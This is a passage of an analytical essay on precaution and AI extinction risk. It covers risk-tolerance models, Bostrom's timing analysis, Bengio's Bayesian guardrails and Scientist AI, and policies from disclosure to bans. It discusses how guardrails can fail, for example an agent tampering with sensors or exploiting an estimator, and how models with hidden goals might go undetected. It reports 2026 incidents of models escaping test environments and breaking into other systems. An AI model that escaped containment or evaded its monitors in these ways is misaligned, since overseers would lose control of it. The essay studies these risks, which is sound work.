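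The results below use 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year. A higher coefficient of risk aversion means extra consumption loses value faster. The last column repeats the calculation with a lower figure for what people consume today.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk, as published | If people now consume 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
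| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | about 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that the planner should accept almost no risk. But their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. That number is plausible as yearly consumption in dollars but much too high as a multiple of the minimum. It puts people so close to the ceiling on well-being that even enormous growth would hardly improve their lives. With a multiple of 100, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 6%, which is still below Hinton's usual 10% to 20% but above the AI authors' median of 5%.

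This change weakens their other main conclusion much less. Even with a coefficient of 1, they find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With the lower starting consumption, the figure is about 77%. They cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and billions on making AI more capable. The case for spending far more on research into the danger doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

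The planner in these calculations decides once, without learning anything first. She might refuse a 1% risk today but build the same system later, after finding out that it is safe. The figures show the stakes of the choice but leave out the value of postponing it.

### The people who die in the meantime

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Similarly, the OECD notes that both spending on preventing climate change and damage to the climate may be irreversible. The most serious irreversible harm from delaying AI is the death of people whom better medicine would have saved.

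Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the danger of AI, now makes the fullest case against a long wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence at once therefore increases life expectancy if

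(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would still be 33%.

These figures compare building now with never building. A government can also wait for the technology to become safer. To model this, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year and that people face a 2.5% chance of dying each year while they wait. He then calculates how long a wait would maximize the life expectancy of people now alive, with the following results.

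| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| 10% | Build now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when research is neither very slow nor very fast and the starting risk is high. If research is very slow, too many people die for too little extra safety, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Even a wait that removed the danger completely could be too long. In this model, building now at a 50% risk of killing everyone gives people an average of 700 more years, while waiting 40 years for perfect safety gives them about 540, because most of them would die during the wait.

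The 2.5% death rate makes short delays look worse than they are. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, as though everyone were equally likely to die in any year. But most people are young or middle-aged, and 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the population a year. With that rate in the formula, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if we account for people aging while they wait. The correction doesn't change the 97% limit, but it makes a delay of several years much easier to justify.

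Bostrom tries many other assumptions. Caring less about the distant future or disliking risk usually favors a longer wait, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better favors a shorter one. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early start, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should also wait less.

He also considers medical progress without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before building superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. That is a large omission, because less powerful AI might provide much of the medical benefit without the danger, as Bengio hopes.

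Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He pointed out in 2003 that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. Someone who takes that view has to worry less about people dying during the wait and more about whether something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the danger of launching advanced AI with these background dangers. He is surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warns that selfish people have reason to accept more risk than is good for humanity.

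Growiec and Prettner suggest that without AI, humanity could expect to survive natural disasters for at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. Even an expected lifespan of 3,000 years implies only about a 0.3% chance of extinction during a ten-year wait. By that estimate, fear of other catastrophes is a weak reason to accept a risk of several percent from AI.

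Bostrom's paper angered some people who had learned about AI risk from him. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, so he doesn't think a fast launch is in his own interest.

When Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that it presents the surgery comparison as a general truth, although the comparison depends on unusual assumptions that the paper should have stressed from the start. The reply was that the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", makes these assumptions clear, and that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Both points are right, but a government that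 ignores future generations would still want to know how much the answer changes if it includes them. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whether a pause would teach enough

Bostrom had to assume how fast safety research would reduce the risk, because nobody has measured it. Fisher and Hanemann ask of any irreversible project whether people can get the information they need only by going ahead, and if so, how far they have to go. Both questions apply here. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

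AI research is partly like each of these. Anthropic's experiments on teaching models ethical reasoning didn't require a more powerful system, so researchers could continue that kind of work during a pause. But Anthropic learned about the 2026 break-ins only because its models had real access to the internet, in a situation its earlier tests hadn't covered. Some dangerous behaviour may similarly appear only in systems more capable than today's.

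Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligence, when they can study the actual system and use its help. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan makes sense if developers can safely study a superintelligence before they release it. If Yudkowsky is right that the first system capable of killing everyone may do so before its developers understand it, then building it is the irreversible step, and pausing afterward is too late.

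A pause can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reveal every dangerous system. In the example where waiting reduces the benefit by 5%, suppose that a pause reveals only some of the dangerous systems but never leads anyone to mistake a safe system for a dangerous one.

| Probability of catastrophe | Best choice without a pause | Share of dangerous systems the pause must expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Build now | Even 100% isn't enough |
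| 1% | Build now | 50% |
| 5% | Build now | 10% |
| 10% | Never build | 15% |
| 20% | Never build | 62% |

At a 5% risk, even poor tests would justify the delay. They would need to catch only 10% of the dangerous systems, or about 28% if they also wrongly flagged one safe system in ten. The required share is higher at a 20% risk because the alternative is never to build, and a government should abandon that option only if the tests catch most of the dangerous systems.

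Nobody knows what share of models with hidden bad goals a real pause would expose. Researchers could partly find out by training some models to have such goals and asking another team, without telling it which models they are, to identify them after a month and again after a year. If the team did no better the second time, waiting longer would probably achieve little. A better result after a year would be encouraging, though models that people can corrupt and study may be much easier to catch than a superintelligence trying not to be caught.

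## Bengio's attempt to build the same caution into an AI system

A government can apply caution to a whole technology by delaying superintelligence. Bengio also wants to build caution into AI systems, by having software check every action an AI agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. His research on this is behind the optimism he expressed to Fortune in January 2026.

In an August 2024 blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls today's safety tests "spot checks", which can miss dangerous cases. He proposes a guardrail instead, a program that estimates the risk of a particular action in a particular situation and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

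Several theories of the world can fit all the data so far and still disagree about what an action will do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others may outvote the member who is right. If it always obeys its most worried member, it will never underestimate the danger, but that comes close to maximin and lets one alarmist veto everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its plausibility and let only the more plausible ones block an action.

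### Three theories and a cut-off

The guardrail works in five steps:

1. Keep many theories of how the world works, each with a starting weight.
2. When new data arrive, multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave to those data, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. When an agent proposes an action, calculate the probability of harm under each theory.
4. Drop the theories with too little weight, and take the highest probability of harm among the rest.
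5. Block the action if that probability is above a set limit.

Suppose three theories, one calm, one moderate and one alarming, start with equal weights. The data are twice as probable under the calm theory as under the moderate one, and six times as probable as under the alarming one. The weights then become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
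| Calm | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Alarming | 0.1 | 40% | 4% |

The last column adds up to the weighted average, about 4.4%. The cautious rule returns 40% if the cut-off for plausibility is low enough to include a theory with a weight of 0.1, but only 1% if the cut-off is 0.2. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the fortyfold difference comes entirely from the choice of cut-off.

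The cautious rule can be less cautious than the average. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 2% would block this one if it used the average, which is 4.4%. It would allow the action if it used the cautious rule with a cut-off of 0.2, because that cut-off excludes the alarming theory.

The public argument about AI also depends on which theories are plausible enough to count. Bengio can object to "non-trivial" risks in an essay without giving a number, but someone has to enter a number before a guardrail can run.

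### What the bounds guarantee

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the guardrail won't underestimate the true risk. Stating the bounds takes a few symbols:

- H is the event that harm occurs.
- x is the situation together with the proposed action.
- D is all the data so far.
- τ is any theory, and τ* is the true one.
- P(τ) is a theory's starting weight, and P(τ | D) is its weight after the data.
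- P(H | x, τ, D) is the probability of harm according to theory τ.

The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, like repeated rolls of the same die. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D). Once there are enough data,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D).

In words, the true risk is no higher than the risk according to τ̃. This is because, with enough data, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. τ̃ has no more weight than the true theory but at least as large a product, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. In the example, τ̃ is the alarming theory, so the rule returns 40%. The rule doesn't need a cut-off, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

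An agent breaks the assumption of independence, because its actions change what it observes next. For such data the paper uses a cut-off, α. It ranks the theories by weight, and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of plausible theories S, and let δ be the chance of failure that the developers accept. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

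P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ the largest P(H | x, τ, D) among the theories τ in S.

This works because evidence rarely counts strongly against the true theory. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

The condition on α is strict. In the example, each theory starts with a weight of one third, so a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off below 0.017. A cut-off of 0.1 can guarantee the bound with a probability of just under 70%, and a cut-off of 0.2 with just under 40%. The paper also gives a weaker bound that needs no cut-off. It is the largest product in the table divided by δ × P(τ*). With δ at 5%, this bound on the probability of harm is 240%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

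A guardrail for the real world would need far more than three theories. With a million equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee would require a cut-off below one in 20 million. Many far-fetched theories could then count as plausible, and at least one would probably predict harm from almost any useful action.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each possible list is a theory, and there are only 1,024 of them, so a computer can calculate the weight of each one exactly. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, but if a payment exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as a company's most profitable choices might be when profit conflicts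 with safety.

Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the results are averages over 10,000 games. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the machine often exploded. With α in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

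So the cautious rule had no clear advantage over simple averaging, but the test may have been unfair to it. The agent's starting weights exactly matched the way the computer chose the hidden list, and averaging works best under that condition. Real developers can't expect their starting weights to be that accurate.

When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, guardrails with a high α usually underestimated the danger. They overestimated it more often for safer arms, where a mistake matters less.

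Even when the guardrail used the true theory, the machine often exploded if the limit was a 10% risk per action. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of an explosion. The limit per action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 10,000 actions requires a limit of about one in a million per action.

### Where the guarantee stops

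Both bounds require the true theory to be among those the system considers. The paper shows what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. The weights on the two theories swing back and forth forever, and at times the system is almost certain of one of them, though both are false. A critical note on the LessWrong forum, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, asks whether anyone can enforce such conditions without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. For the condition that the true theory is included, the answer is probably no, because nobody can check that it is included without knowing what it is.

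Developers could include every theory that someone can write as a computer program, which would cover every known scientific model. But each theory would then start with a tiny weight, and the cut-off would have to be even smaller.

Some theories also make identical predictions until it is too late. One theory might define harm as actual harm, and another as whatever the sensors record as harm. No data can distinguish the two while the sensors work, and if an agent tampers with the sensors, the new data will favour the wrong theory. A low cut-off keeps both theories under consideration, so if the true one counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This example is a better argument for considering minority theories than the slot machine is.

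Calculating the weights is hard outside toy examples, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them. The network will make mistakes, which an agent may learn to exploit through the actions it proposes. Training itself could also leave loopholes where the network underestimates harm, according to GS AI seminars' announcement of a talk by Bengio, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*. Developers would then be relying on one neural network they don't fully understand to control another. According to a LessWrong post about the paper, also called *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, the aim is "a safety case involving proofs", not "a formal proof of safety".

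The system also needs a definition of harm. The paper assumes a source of information about harm and leaves building it to future work. Bengio suggests describing harm in ordinary language and having the system keep several interpretations of the description, each with its own weight. An ambiguous rule would then make the guardrail more cautious, but it could make the guardrail too cautious to be useful. The paper lists excessive caution as an unsolved problem, because some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One possible remedy is to let the system learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

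### An AI without goals

A guardrail's reliability depends on its estimates, which a system with goals of its own might distort to achieve those goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to do scientific research, to provide a guardrail for agents that companies build anyway, and to study how to build superintelligence more safely. The proposal cites the precautionary principle.

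Even honest predictions can change the world, as when an election forecast influences voters. To avoid this, the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. Developers would first rewrite the training text so that it records who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026), a company's claim that its product is safe becomes a record that the company said so on a certain date. The system then has to judge for itself whether the product is safe, and it should be less likely to absorb the goals of the people who wrote the text. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it, which removes one incentive for the system to steer events.

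The 2026 paper has its own bound. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar overall error. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either number in practice.

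It argues that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot approves 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls these numbers illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single blind spot in a neural network could cause most of those errors at once.

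Unlike the 2024 guardrail, this one uses the system's overall probability of harm, which is the weighted average, so in the three-theory example it would use 4.4% rather than 40%. The bound also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, and the paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for that reasoner to recognise every hazard. The 2024 paper began with the worry that a minority theory might be true, and the newer bound doesn't protect against that. Developers could partly compensate by lowering the limit on the acceptable probability of harm.

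The newer guardrail also compares acting with holding back, and treats holding back as the safe choice. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that is about to install a software patch, which might fix a security hole, interrupt an essential service or open another hole. If the guardrail blocks the patch, the original hole stays open. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle, that inaction has risks too, therefore also applies to the guardrail.

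### What LawZero has produced

Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, after concluding that public warnings weren't enough, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The non-profit started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In mid-2026 LawZero had about 25 researchers and hoped to reach about 70 by the end of the year. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, Huang's company.

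By late November 2026, LawZero had published the Scientist AI proposal, the formal safety argument and a non-technical overview. It had also run experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of the tested types of disturbance during training, so a model might learn to tell when it is being trained, which matters for safety.

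LawZero doesn't seem to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI. The July 2026 paper lists the requirements for rewriting the training text but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Lu and Bengio describe the system as one layer of protection, alongside independent checks, monitoring and limits on what agents can access.

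## Which policies the argument supports

People who accept the uncertainty argument have called for policies ranging from more safety research to a worldwide halt. They differ because uncertainty alone can't justify the stronger policies, which also depend on questions such as what a delay would achieve and whether governments could enforce it.

| Policy, from weakest to strongest | Main extra premise |
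|---|---|
| More safety research | Research can make AI safer or show how dangerous it is |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Developers learn about dangers that outsiders would otherwise miss |
| Licensing, with proof of safety before training or release | Someone can tell safe systems from dangerous ones, and keeping some safe ones off the market is worth the cost |
| A halt until stated conditions are met | The delay will produce the missing knowledge, and enough countries will comply |
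| A permanent ban | No discovery could make superintelligence acceptable, and governments can enforce the ban forever |

### Research and disclosure

The argument supports more safety research with almost no extra premises. If nobody knows whether people can control a superintelligence, it is worth funding research to find out, and even someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can agree.

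The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from May 2023 is compatible with mild policies. Its signatories wanted the world to prioritize the risk as it does pandemics and nuclear war, but they named no measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, and these companies went on building more powerful systems. The comparison doesn't imply a particular policy either, since governments fight pandemics mainly with monitoring and vaccines, and restrain nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections.

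Disclosure rules make sense if developers have information that others need. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models were responsible, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. A less alert victim might not have noticed the attack. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its incidents, so requiring developers to report incidents would achieve little unless they also had to look for them.

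In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called in an open letter for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), they also want developers to report every containment failure, and the reports to become public eventually so that others can learn from them. Until a formal regime exists, they want developers to initially keep models that can carry out cyberattacks off external networks.

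The scientists can make this case without appealing to the possibility of extinction. They point to models that have already escaped from badly secured tests and broken into other organisations' systems. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quotes their warning that, without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". LeCun didn't sign it, and argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Containment standards address such failures, so he could accept the standards and still reject the fear of extinction.

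A developer loses little by isolating a model during testing, but an agent that could never go online would be useless to most customers. The scientists also argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a White House accord that has no formal enforcement mechanism. The escapes are some evidence that such promises fail, since they happened at companies that already had their own safety policies, but uncertainty about superintelligence doesn't show this.

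### Licensing and the burden of proof

Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. Under the licensing system he proposed, companies "must prove to the public that their products will not be dangerous".

This legal burden of proof differs from the one he placed on sceptics in 2024, when he asked for very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. If a sceptic can't supply that evidence, the argument fails and the question of how dangerous AI is stays open, whereas a developer who can't supply it may not build the system.

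The burden of proof in debate is easy to defend. "There is nothing to worry about" is a much stronger claim than "it will probably be fine", and people who make strong claims should be able to support them. The same goes for people who are sure of disaster. The legal burden of proof needs a separate defence, because a law can't leave the question open. Whoever bears the burden loses when neither side has good evidence, so a system that nobody can yet prove safe or dangerous is forbidden if the burden is on developers and allowed if it is on regulators.

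Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, defend the legal burden with an argument from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. In a 1995 dispute over French nuclear tests, he reasoned that the party threatening the damage may hold most of the information about it. AI developers likewise have the models, the training records and the test results. That is a good reason to make them disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to make them prove safety, because the most important missing information is how a superintelligence would behave, and developers don't know that either.

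Bengio also argues that licensing would give companies an incentive to develop AI safely. A company that could sell a product only after proving it safe would have a strong reason to pay for safety research. But the incentive works only if the company thinks proof is possible. Otherwise it would do better to lobby against the law or move to another country.

A developer might show that a weak system is incapable of catastrophic harm by letting independent testers remove its safeguards and try hard to make it do something dangerous. Showing this gets harder as systems become more capable, and a superintelligence would almost certainly fail the test.

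A developer could instead show that a dangerous system can't get out. Engineers can test barriers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July through a previously unknown vulnerability, and physically disconnecting a computer from the internet closes that route. Good containment might justify training and studying a powerful system, but it wouldn't justify releasing one, since customers would want to connect it to other things.

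Before releasing a system capable of causing a catastrophe, a developer would have to show that it won't cause one. Passing tests wouldn't be enough, and nobody yet has a reliable way to determine a system's goals or to train it to have safe ones.

Bengio's two requirements, that a system be safe to train and safe to deploy, call for different evidence. Before training, there is no system to test, so a licensing authority would have to judge from smaller systems and the barriers around the new one. An authority that applied his rule strictly could approve many ordinary products, but it would have to block the release of any superintelligence until researchers made a breakthrough.

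A University of Oxford press release (2024) quotes a complaint that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. The comparison is a fair argument for having rules. But inspectors can enforce the rules for sandwich shops because people know what makes a kitchen safe, and people don't yet know what would make superintelligence safe.

The authority would also have to decide how much proof is enough. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, called for safety protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Someone who is 99% sure that a system is safe could say it meets this standard, but the remaining 1% risk is a million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. As a legal precedent, the letter cites an OECD principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". This standard is even looser, since people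 can call a risk reasonable if the benefits are large. The letter also contains a better rule, that confidence in a system's safety should increase with the size of its potential effects. Under this rule, a translation app would need much less proof than a system that could take over a power grid.

### Halts that end when conditions are met

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. The labs and independent experts would write safety protocols during the pause. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter doesn't explain how anyone would verify the pause.

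The letter's extra premise is that six months would be long enough to write such protocols. That now looks wrong, because more than three and a half years later nobody has protocols that make the most powerful systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If every lab had complied, the signatories would soon have had to choose between resuming without the protocols and extending the pause indefinitely. The letter's wording, "at least" six months, allows an extension, but a government that agreed to six months might not have agreed to extend the pause.

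The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 avoids this problem because it ties the end of the halt to knowledge instead of a date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, along with "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

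The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings have the same practical effect until the conditions are met. After that, the wording allows the prohibition to be lifted but doesn't require it.

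The uncertainty argument has as a premise that experts disagree, and the condition of scientific consensus keeps the prohibition in place for as long as they do, which could be a long time. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. If a broad consensus means that 90% of researchers put the risk that low, the share would have to more than double, and 5% is still a high risk of extinction. A sceptic can object that a stubborn minority could block a safe technology for decades. The word "broad" implies that unanimity isn't necessary, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists.

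Public buy-in has a different justification, which is that everyone would bear the risk and so should have a say. Under this condition, even a superintelligence that all experts considered safe would stay illegal if the public didn't want it. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation, but people can want regulation without objecting to a race.

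### Halts that could last for decades

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a plan from MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI and monitors training that uses more than 10²². Some existing models already exceed the higher limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Coalition members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with stronger means.

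The plan would also restrict research, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in five years would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today (3⁵). To hold AI at the same level of ability, the coalition would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring now starts. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. A halt that lasts decades therefore requires much more control over people's work than a six-month halt.

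Scher and colleagues argue for the plan partly from uncertainty. They think disaster is likely, but they also write that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that their case only requires showing that success is "far from guaranteed". These premises support some kind of precaution, but not specifically one that lasts for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for a longer one in case alignment turns out to be very hard. They also acknowledge the plan's drawbacks, which include losing beneficial uses of AI and creating powers that governments could abuse.

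They would consider lifting the halt they propose once alignment researchers had succeeded for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and a globally monitored project existed to build one carefully. These conditions resemble those of the October 2025 statement, but people would disagree about when researchers had met them. Someone who is merely uncertain can treat a halt as provisional and let good evidence shorten it, but a person who accepts the confident mechanism argument, as Victor did, might never consider the evidence good enough. The halt could then unintentionally become an indefinite ban.

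The uncertainty argument doesn't justify a permanent ban, because even if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence today, someone may learn how later. A permanent ban requires the further claim that control is impossible, or that people shouldn't build a superintelligence even if they could control it. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the October 2025 statement, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, but by definition it is only more capable than people. If Fry is right, scientists could never reach an honest consensus that it is safe, and the conditional prohibition he signed would be permanent.

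### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments that wait for clear evidence of danger may act too late, and governments that act early may regulate the wrong thing. Bengio and his colleagues on the International AI Safety Report call this the "evidence dilemma".

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should base policy on evidence and help produce it. They recommend tests before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. The paper's co-authors include Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

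In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding a high standard of evidence before acting can become a reason for delay, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. They add that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to publish about their own products and new kinds of harm have left no record to study. They list 15 ways for governments to get better evidence, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

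Both groups therefore support disclosure, but they differ on how much evidence should come before stricter rules. How much is sensible depends partly on how long rules take to make. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force 39 months later. If the length of task that AI agents can handle keeps doubling every seven months, it will increase almost fiftyfold in 39 months. The evidence lawmakers collect when they begin drafting will then come from much weaker systems than the finished law has to cover.

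Starting earlier has its own problem, because an early rule, such as a fixed limit on computation, may soon be out of date.

As a partial solution, a group of scientists proposed in 2024 an international body that would make sure states adopt "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A tripwire is an event that a government names in advance, along with what it will do if the event occurs. For example, a law could require a licence for all further training by any company whose model has broken into someone else's systems. Lawmakers would do the slow work of writing and passing the law before the evidence arrived, and developers would avoid the restriction if the event never happened.

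Tripwires work only if a warning comes before the catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues recall that small island states made a similar point about climate change in 1991, when the evidence was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said they couldn't risk waiting for conclusive proof, because "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

### Whether states already have a legal duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to take precautions against human extinction from AI. They begin with the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties and has since spread to public health. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, an international tribunal said that states must take care even when scientific evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This threshold is low, so if the rule also covers AI, Uuk and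 colleagues' verdict of "weakly plausible" might meet it.

Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the right to life, which requires states to refrain from killing people and to protect them from foreseeable threats, even ones that aren't imminent. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, although it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have to regulate AI developers, since human rights law doesn't yet bind companies directly.

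The weakest step is extending precaution from the environment and health to AI. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars still restrict it to the environment. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied a stricter test, requiring a "real and immediate risk", to threats to particular people. Enforcement would be difficult too. China has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it, and the United States hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the treaty's committee.

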